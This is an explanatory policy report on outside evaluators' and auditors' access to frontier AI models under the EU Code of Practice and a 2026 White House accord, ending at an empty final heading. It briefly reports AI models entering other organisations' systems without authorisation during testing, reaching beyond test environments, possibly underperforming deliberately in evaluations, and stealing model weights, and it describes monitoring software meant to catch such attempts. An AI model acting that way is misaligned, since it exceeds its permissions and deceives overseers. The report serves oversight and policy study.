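# Third-party access to frontier AI safety research and evaluations under voluntary codes

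## What are voluntary AI safety codes, and who needs access under them?

A voluntary AI safety code is a written set of promises about testing, security and disclosure that companies developing AI models may choose to sign. Governments have brokered most of these codes. The promises usually concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Some also cover who outside the company may check its safety work, and with what access. Two codes matter most at the end of 2026. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) on 10 July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Six US companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is a form of self-regulation centred on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major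 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Without outside checks, the public has to take a developer's word for what its model can do and how well the safeguards work. In mid-2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. Testing has grown since, but the public still depends on developers' own accounts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties in Europe's rules still rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

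### The law behind the EU Code

The AI Act binds every provider in its scope, whether or not the provider has signed a voluntary code. Its rules for general-purpose AI models cover any model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, except models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. In practice, regulators start from the amount of computation used in training. CSET gave the thresholds as 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The second category is for the most capable general models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It already included GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

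"Systemic risk" is a loose term. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about what such models might do into the law rather than resolving it. The EU Code narrows the term somewhat by requiring signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over a model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks, which leaves much room for disagreement about what to test for.

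Two articles contain the duties. Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, including their evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, which is the only one of these items that has to be public. Confidentiality rules protect whatever the authorities obtain (European Commission, *Article 53*).

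Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the hardware that holds them. It does not require providers to let outside researchers run the evaluations.

Both articles leave open how a company should do these things. Article 56 says the AI Office should encourage codes of practice to fill the gap. Independent experts wrote the EU Code in consultation with companies, academics and civil society. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53. Its third chapter, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The terms of this chapter include access for some outside evaluators.

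### What a signature proves

Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. Under Article 53(4), a provider that complies with a harmonised standard earns a "presumption of conformity", meaning that EU regulators will assume it complies with the Act, but only for the duties that the standard covers. Commentators often misdescribe the Code's legal effect. CSET, for instance, wrote that signing the Code brings this presumption. According to the Code's opening objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (reproduced in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website with the full text).

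Under a presumption of conformity, the AI Office would have to treat a company as compliant unless the Office could show otherwise. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Office may reject that argument. A company could therefore keep every commitment in the Safety and Security chapter and still fall short of Article 55.

Signing the Code brings advantages. The European Commission has told signatories that it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". It also promised to be patient with companies that needed time after July 2025 to put all the measures in place. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and one that opts out of a chapter loses the advantages for that chapter.

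The access terms in the Code are part of the case a company makes to its regulator, not a contract with outside testers. A researcher whom a signatory turns away therefore has no obvious claim of her own under the Code, and any pressure on the signatory has to come from the AI Office.

The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union, though it was never very clear what that would have meant for a company that had not signed. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed the article in July 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 56*, which the firm has checked against the official consolidated text, no longer includes this power. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* still includes it, but that page mixes old and new wording. If Holistic AI's copy is right, the Code will remain voluntary.

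The legal duties behind the code have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including their number and what each company had changed in response, according to Uuk's newsletter.

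### Who has signed, and what the others must do

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, with no sign of a change since. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers.

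Nearly all the leading US developers have accepted the Safety and Security chapter, but Meta has not. This matters more for safety testing than the total of 21 firms, since most of them do not build models anywhere near the systemic-risk category.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act and must prove compliance by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with each of the Code's measures. It may also receive more requests from the AI Office for information and model access than a signatory does, because the regulator knows less about how the company works. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reads the August requests as a sign that the AI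 Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

The Code has therefore become a standard for judging even the companies that refused to sign it, which helps the regulator more than anyone else. Meta may have to give the AI Office access to its models more often than Google does, but it has made no promise under the Code to evaluators, academics or engineers at rival companies. Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed the White House accord but not the EU Code, so whether a company counts as a signatory depends on which code is meant.

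### Earlier and later pledges

Promises about outside testing are older than either code. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed with the Biden White House to have both their own staff and outside experts probe their models for flaws before release (red-teaming). They also promised bounties or other incentives for third parties who find and report weaknesses. Eight more companies joined that September. The agreement did not specify who the testers would be, how much they would see or whether they could publish. In May 2024 sixteen companies, this time including xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks (written policies for assessing and limiting severe risks), to consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate,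 and to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in judging the risks. Because of the words "if at all", a company could keep that last promise by explaining that no outsider had taken part.

In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed a newer pledge, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. In early December LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Companies readily sign such texts. The EU Code differs because a regulator with the power to fine can ask a signatory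 to back up its statements.

### The outsiders and what they need

"Third-party access" covers people with different jobs. External evaluators are people or organisations outside an AI company that test its model with access the company has granted. One is METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Auditors check a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, and may rely largely on records and staff interviews without using the model. Independent researchers, many of them academics or security specialists, study models without being selected or hired by a developer. They usually use the same products as other customers, under terms of service that may forbid the tests they want to run.

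Engineers at companies that have not signed a code are another kind of outsider. They are building their own models rather than checking someone else's, and they would like to know which dangers other developers have found, which tests revealed them and which safeguards worked. Sharing this information is in everyone else's interest too, because a dangerous model does the same harm whether or not its developer signed a code.

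Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model queries and read its responses. Grey-box access also lets the tester see or adjust some of the model's internals, for example by viewing the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or by training it further through an interface that the company controls. White-box access lets the tester inspect and alter everything, including the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model.

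Access to two other things can matter as much as access to the weights. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which companies often hide from ordinary users. The other is a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If the public version refuses a tester's request for help with a pathogen, the tester learns something about the refusals but almost nothing about the model's knowledge of pathogens.

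Third parties also need unpublished information from the company about what went into training, how the safeguards work, what its own tests found, and which incidents it has had. Auditors depend on this information more than on access to the model, and evaluators need it to decide what to examine.

Evaluators need enough time with a model, because finding the most it can do takes repeated attempts with different prompts and tools. If an evaluator gets only a few days before a launch and finds nothing dangerous, that is weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

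Evaluation methods are the test questions, the scoring rules and the software that lets a model act on a computer during a test. Others need them to repeat a result or to run the same test on their own model. But some have to stay private. Published questions may end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test, and a detailed test on weapons could teach someone about them.

Other people learn what a tester found only if the tester is allowed to publish it. A company can fairly ask for a delay while it repairs a flaw, but if it can veto publication, it can keep the finding to itself. Independent researchers often have a more basic concern, which is that their work could get them sued or their accounts banned. A safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects good-faith research, would remove that risk.

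No code sets these needs out group by group. The table infers them from the work each group does.

| | The model | Non-public information | Time | Evaluation methods | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators | Yes, often beyond black-box | Yes, to aim the tests | Weeks, ideally before release | Mostly their own, plus the company's for comparison | Yes |
| Auditors | Only if the audit includes testing | Yes, above all records and staff | Enough to follow up on gaps | The company's, to judge whether they are sound | At least for the conclusions |
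| Independent researchers | Yes, without fear of a ban | Helpful | Continued access to the version under study | Yes, to repeat results | Yes |
| Engineers at non-signatories | No | Yes, on risks and safeguards | Early enough to change their own model | Yes | No, but they depend on others having it |

Some of these requests are much riskier for a company than others. A company cannot take back stolen weights, and a leaked account of how a safeguard works may show an attacker how to get around it. Describing a test or promising not to sue carries much less risk.

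## What access does the EU Code of Practice promise to outside evaluators?

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) provides for outside testing at two stages. Before a signatory releases a model, both its own staff and external evaluators must test it. After release, the signatory must give a number of external evaluators free access so that testing can continue. Evaluators can expect more information and support before release, and more protection afterwards if the company is unhappy with them.

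At both stages the evaluators must be "independent external". The chapter's glossary defines this as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free of its control when reaching conclusions. A company may still pay its evaluators, but the definition does not specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent.

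### Testing before release

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. Appendix 3.5 makes external evaluation part of that assessment for each systemic risk, so a company might need one evaluator who knows about biological weapons and another who knows about hacking. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security. Those who need to see commercially confidential information must agree to protect it.

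The signatory must then give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Appendix 3.4 explains what this involves and applies the same standard to outsiders as to the company's own evaluation teams. Besides the chain of thought and a helpful-only version, access can include the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text), its gradients (which show how small changes to its inputs or weights would alter its output) and its logits (the raw scores it gives each possible next word). Gradients let a tester search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard, instead of guessing through a chat window. The list does not mention the weights themselves, but its last item, "other technical details", could cover them.

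Evaluators get these things "as appropriate". The signatory initially decides what is appropriate, and it must consider the risk that wider access poses to the model's security. A company could therefore offer only an API (a connection that lets software send queries to a model) and argue that this was adequate. Signatories may also run background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights.

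That argument would be weak for the more serious risks. Outside evaluators have to meet the same testing standards in Appendix 3 as the company's own teams. They must use techniques such as further training to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming during tests. Access that makes this impossible is hard to call adequate.

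Evaluators should receive information including the model's specification, its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before a conversation starts), relevant training data, test sets and earlier evaluation results. They should also have a computing budget large enough for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

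Evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Appendix 3.4 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Because this is an example and not a fixed minimum, a company that allowed ten days would not automatically break its commitment, but it would need to explain why its case was unusual. A new or complicated test might take longer.

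Outside testing can continue after launch. A signatory has to repeat the full assessment when something seriously undermines its case that the model is safe, such as a serious incident or a large gain in ability from further training. It must normally do so every six months for its most capable models, though it can reuse any parts that are still sound. Before launch, while a company is only using a model internally, the chapter requires lighter tests that need not follow Appendix 3, so employees could work with a new model for months before any outsider tests it.

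### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access, which presumably means free of charge. They get the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question, with its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if there is one. The signatory can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights.

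Access to the model version with the fewest safeguards is probably the most valuable part of Measure 3.5, because ordinary customers do not get it. In other respects, evaluators get less after release than before it. Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, gradients or training data, and it includes no computing budget or engineering help. It also does not specify how many evaluators are enough, how quickly a company must answer an application, or how long access lasts. It does not give outside evaluators access to stronger models that a company keeps for its own use.

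Signatories must publish "suitable criteria" for assessing applications, which lets applicants check whether they qualify. Criteria, numbers of evaluators and security rules may differ for each kind of access, so a company could admit fifty evaluators to the public version of a model and two to the helpful-only version. Before release there is no such application process, and the company picks its evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office. Companies do not have to give unsuccessful evaluators reasons or hear their appeals, either before or after release.

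Measure 3.5 also lists ways of monitoring a model after release, including bug bounties and scientific work with academics and independent researchers. Signatories must take these examples into account but need not adopt any particular one.

### Retaliation and publication

An evaluator who finds something embarrassing might worry that the company will sue her or close her account. Measure 3.5 forbids "legal or technical retaliation" for testing a model or publishing the findings, as long as the evaluators:

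- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it;
- do not deliberately access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they come across such data, collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law permits;
- do not deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers public safety;
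- do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others (disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat);
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under the last condition, the company's procedure must specify that the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator reports a problem on Monday 7 December 2026, the thirtieth business day, counting from the next day, is Monday 18 January 2027, or Wednesday 20 January if Christmas Day and New Year's Day are excluded. An evaluator who reports her findings early can write her paper during this period.

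A company may delay publication longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. A working method for getting a model to help with a pathogen would clearly qualify, but evidence that the company's own tests were careless should not. The chapter sets no upper limit on the longer delay and names nobody to judge whether it is necessary, so the company makes the first decision. An evaluator who disagrees and publishes anyway risks losing her protection, because following the procedure is one of its conditions.

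The protection also leaves out some ways a company can punish an evaluator. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation and a suspended account technical retaliation, but neither term clearly covers a company that declines to renew an evaluator's access or chooses someone else next time. This matters most to organisations whose work depends on repeated invitations.

The ban on retaliation and the 30-day limit appear only in Measure 3.5 and cover only evaluators who have access under it, not those who test a model before release. Pre-release evaluators depend mainly on their contracts. Under Measure 7.4, a signatory must include any available reports from them in its Model Report, the safety and security report that it sends to the AI Office. It must let the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings", and including a report does not imply that the company endorses it. This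 requirement is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, including commercial ones. Measure 7.4 does not give evaluators a right to publish over the company's objection, and those who have signed an agreement letting the developer veto publication have already given up most of their control.

The AI Office gets more information than the public, which receives at most a summarised Model Report. The company has to tell the Office what access and resources its evaluators had, why it chose them, and whether and how their input affected the decision to release. The company can instead arrange for the evaluators to tell the Office about their access directly, which could produce a franker account, but it doesn't have to.

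In one respect, the rules are stricter on the company before release than after. Before release, it may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission, which helps keep their questions secret. After release, it may access, store and analyse the results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on the tests without permission.

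An organisation that tests the same model before and after release may have different protection depending on when it made a finding. It could avoid this by asking for the terms of Measure 3.5 in its pre-release contract. Measure 8.3 might also help, since its examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who give the authorities information from work they did for the company. A hired evaluator might be covered, but this is only an example, and it concerns reports to authorities.

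Partnership on AI took part in drafting the Code and supports it. Its paper *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the external evaluations but called for later versions to include more detailed guidance on them, both before and after deployment, including "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators". Extending the existing protections to evaluators who test before release would be a modest way to act on this.

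### When a company can skip outside testing

A signatory does not need outside evaluators at either stage if it considers a model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment since. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model, which the chapter assumes for the signatory's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the reference model's risks unacceptable.

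The new model then has to meet three conditions. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Third, the model must have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially. The company can disregard small gains in ability that have no material effect on the risk, but it must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

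This exemption should rarely cover a company's leading model, which will usually score higher than its predecessor on the benchmarks. It better suits smaller and cheaper models, for which a month of outside testing could waste scarce expertise. But the models are compared separately for each risk, so a company could skip outside testing for biological weapons if its new leading model was better at programming but no better at biology.

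The company also runs the benchmarks itself. If both models score near the maximum, it is hard to tell from equal results which is more dangerous. A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it. The drafting chairs gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the market in July 2025, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A small model released today that is no more capable than o3 could reach the market without any outside test. An exempt model also seems able to become the reference for the next one, so small gains could add up across a series of exempt models.

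The main check on this comparison is the Model Report, where the company must justify it to the AI Office. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

A company can also release a model without outside testing if it has tried and failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The chapter's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions. Smaller companies may ask the AI Office for help.

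To launch a model on Monday 1 March 2027 with 20 business days for a call and another 20 for testing, a company would have to publish the call by Monday 4 January and have a model ready to test by Monday 1 February. These dates allow no time for public holidays, negotiating a contract or acting on the results. A company that published its call in February would have difficulty showing that it had searched early.

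It is harder to tell whether a company made a serious offer. If it offered less access than Appendix 3.4 requires, its search would be hard to treat as genuine. But the chapter sets no minimum pay and, before release, no minimum right to publish. Good evaluators might turn down a contract that paid poorly and restricted publication, and the company could then report that it had found nobody. The AI Office would need to see the terms of the offer, as well as the dates of the call, to judge whether the exemption applied.

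A company can use failure to find an evaluator as an excuse only before release. It must still provide access under Measure 3.5 once the model is on the market.

### How the terms changed during drafting

Recital 114, in the AI Act's introductory text, refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The first draft of the Code went further and would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. This testing could also have included a review of the company's own evidence. The Decoder doubted that the AI Office had the expertise for this, and noted that testers would learn a great deal about the technology and have to keep it confidential.

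Under the second draft, companies would have given external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing power, together with "non-restrictive" access to models. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" of giving selected assessors access under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. It asks the drafters to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after deployment, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

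The final chapter meets some of these objections. Access is "adequate" instead of "non-restrictive", and before release, evaluators must have security protocols and agree to protect any confidential information they need. Measure 3.5 includes bug bounties and outside research among its examples, but only in addition to external evaluation. Testing before release is still the general rule, and evaluators are still supposed to get time, computing power and engineering support. The AI Office is no longer one of the suggested testers, and Appendix 3.5 does not include a review of the company's own evidence.

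About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, so the changes cannot be attributed to one lobbying paper. The word "adequate" is also defensible, because completely unrestricted access to an unreleased model would expose a company to theft and leaks, and few companies would have agreed to it. But evaluators now have to argue about what is adequate, usually with the company that controls the model.

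### Who can enforce the terms

The AI Office can put only indirect pressure on a signatory that gives evaluators too little access, because the Commission's fines are for breaches of the Act, and Article 55 does not require outside evaluators. If a signatory refused to appoint any, the Office could treat this as a sign that the company was not following the Code and ask how else it met Article 55. The company might be able to show that it complied by other means.

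The European Commission can obtain much more access than the Code gives evaluators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand that a company provide API access, source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that runs the model. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the Commission's testers do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In April, the trade association CCIA Europe (2026) had told the Commission that the draft would benefit from "significant improvements".

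The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, so an evaluator whom a company has turned away could still test its model. But the expert would work for the Commission and have to protect confidential information. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the company, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint evaluators who have worked for developers, but the organisations with the most experience of testing unreleased models may have to answer questions about their independence.

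The AI Office has already asked companies about outside evaluators. Its first formal requests, in August, were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, as Mätzler reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, how they monitor use of their models after release, and how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model.

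The Commission did not ask every company about evaluators. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received requests, but more than 30 of them were asked about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies asked about safety. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in previous months. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

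No answers about evaluator access appear to be public. The later questions that are publicly known concern safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews covers in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is therefore too early to tell whether the Office will insist on 20 business days, or how many evaluators it will accept as adequate.

The Office's size will affect how closely it can examine companies. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the new enforcement team had 38 members. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. But they expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk obligations. If all 38 people worked only on those companies, there would be between two and eight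 for each.

They also have outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who will support the testing and evaluation of models. With this help, they can probably read Model Reports carefully and challenge a poor excuse for having no evaluator, but they are unlikely to be able to settle every argument over whether an evaluator needed access to gradients.

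### What a refused evaluator can do

If a signatory rejects an evaluator's application that meets its published criteria, or grants access too limited to be useful, the Code gives the evaluator no claim of their own. None of the AI Office's three official channels for reporting wrongdoing covers these situations either.

| Channel | Who can use it | Covers Articles 53 to 55? | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
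| AI Act Complaint Tool | Anyone | No | No |
| Complaints channel for downstream providers | Companies whose AI systems are built on the model | Yes | No |
| AI Act Whistleblower Tool | People professionally connected to the provider | Yes | Yes |

According to RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, Article 85 of the Act allows any person or organisation to complain of an infringement to the relevant market surveillance authority. But the Office's general complaint tool handles complaints about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers.

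The European Commission has a separate channel for complaints about those duties, but only companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can use it, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Such a company could complain, perhaps with an evaluator's help, that a developer's safety evaluations were inadequate. It would have to give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach of the Act. But refusing to admit a particular evaluator is not in itself a breach.

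The business might also be reluctant to complain about its own supplier. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that complainants have to give their names, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the company they complain about can gain access to it. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the business that made it has the right to give its views before the Commission closes them, but the rules don't give evaluators that right.

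The whistleblower tool is more promising for people already working with a developer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors among its intended users, along with employees, shareholders and members of management bodies. A hired evaluator who saw a company hide a dangerous result could probably use it. Legal protection for people who report through the tool was due to begin in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. An applicant whom a company rejected would probably not qualify, because they have no professional connection with that company.

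She can still write to the AI Office informally. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*) that the Office would monitor concerns raised by EU citizens and national regulators and maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. If her letter is specific, the Office could compare it with the company's published criteria and Model Report, then send the company a formal request for information. But it does not have to do any of this, or tell her what it decided.

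## What access would auditors get under the White House accord?

Auditors under the White House accord would get whatever access the company agreed to give them. The accord requires each signatory to bring in an outsider but, unlike the EU Code, does not list what an evaluator should receive. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact and "deliberately light-touch". President Trump posted it on Truth Social on 29 September 2026, with a page of signatures.

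Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. These incidents probably explain why such a short accord has a separate sentence on hacking by models.

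### The four layers

The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in most detail:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
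2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who carries out independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

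Banks manage financial risk in a similar way, but their outside auditors follow published standards and answer to a regulator. The accord has neither so far. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and update them as models improve, and they accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

### The six signatories

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the accord. The last company is named differently across sources. Duball and Basu list xAI; Martinez (2026), in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*, lists SpaceXAI; and the White House's December statement lists SpaceX. Each list has six companies and the other five are always the same, so the three names almost certainly refer to one signatory. The difference could still matter for the fourth layer, which depends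 on a board of directors, because SpaceX's board also oversees rockets and satellites.

Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI are not among the six.

### The dates set in December

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published dates that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

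By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The White House's wording on board reviews is weaker. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the same date to review its compliance with the accord, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

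A company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably check, so the two may have to agree on the scope of the audit before they know what it should cover. They could leave room in the contract to widen it later.

The first board meeting will also come too early for much of an audit. Suppose an auditor hired on 31 December starts on Monday 4 January and takes 20 business days, the EU Code's example of a period for testing a model. The work would end on Friday 29 January, two days before the deadline for the board meeting, or on Monday 1 February if the auditor takes the Martin Luther King holiday. Neither date leaves time to write a report before the deadline. The directors will probably review plans and appointments at the meeting and receive the findings later. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their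 work.

### What an auditor could see

It is not entirely clear whether auditors are supposed to test the models. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, which would be hard to do without using the systems. But webindia123 and Mascellino describe the job as checking whether the company's controls work. Their accounts are more detailed, so this narrower reading is safer.

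The December statement adds to the confusion by describing the companies as hiring an auditor to "monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuing work, whereas a company could arrange an assessment just once. The statement also drops the word "evaluator", which may just be shorthand. If the omission was deliberate, it suggests that the auditors would be firms that check records and procedures rather than organisations that test models.

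Under the narrower reading, audits could still vary widely. For example, a company might use software to detect its models trying to break into other systems. An auditor could read the company's policy on the software and interview the staff who run it. A more careful auditor would check how staff responded to a sample of past alerts. In the most demanding check, the auditor would have a model attempt something forbidden to see whether the software caught it, which would require access to the model and the company's internal systems. Any of these would seem to satisfy the third layer.

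One signatory has gone well beyond that minimum. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic cited the accord when it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The accord was not the only reason for this, since Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment earlier in September. The announcement shows that the accord is compatible with deep access, but it does not give auditors at other companies a right to the same treatment.

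Eleven days before the accord was signed, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside an AI company, should have access to or how they should report their findings. There was also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, it wrote. The accord resolved none of these questions.

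An auditor under the accord might see more than an evaluator under the EU Code in one respect. The accord's first layer covers controls during training, and under the third layer an outsider checks the controls. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask how a company supervises a model that only its employees are using, at a stage when the EU Code does not require outside testing. This would be valuable because several of the incidents that led to the accord happened during the companies' own tests.

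### Who reads the result

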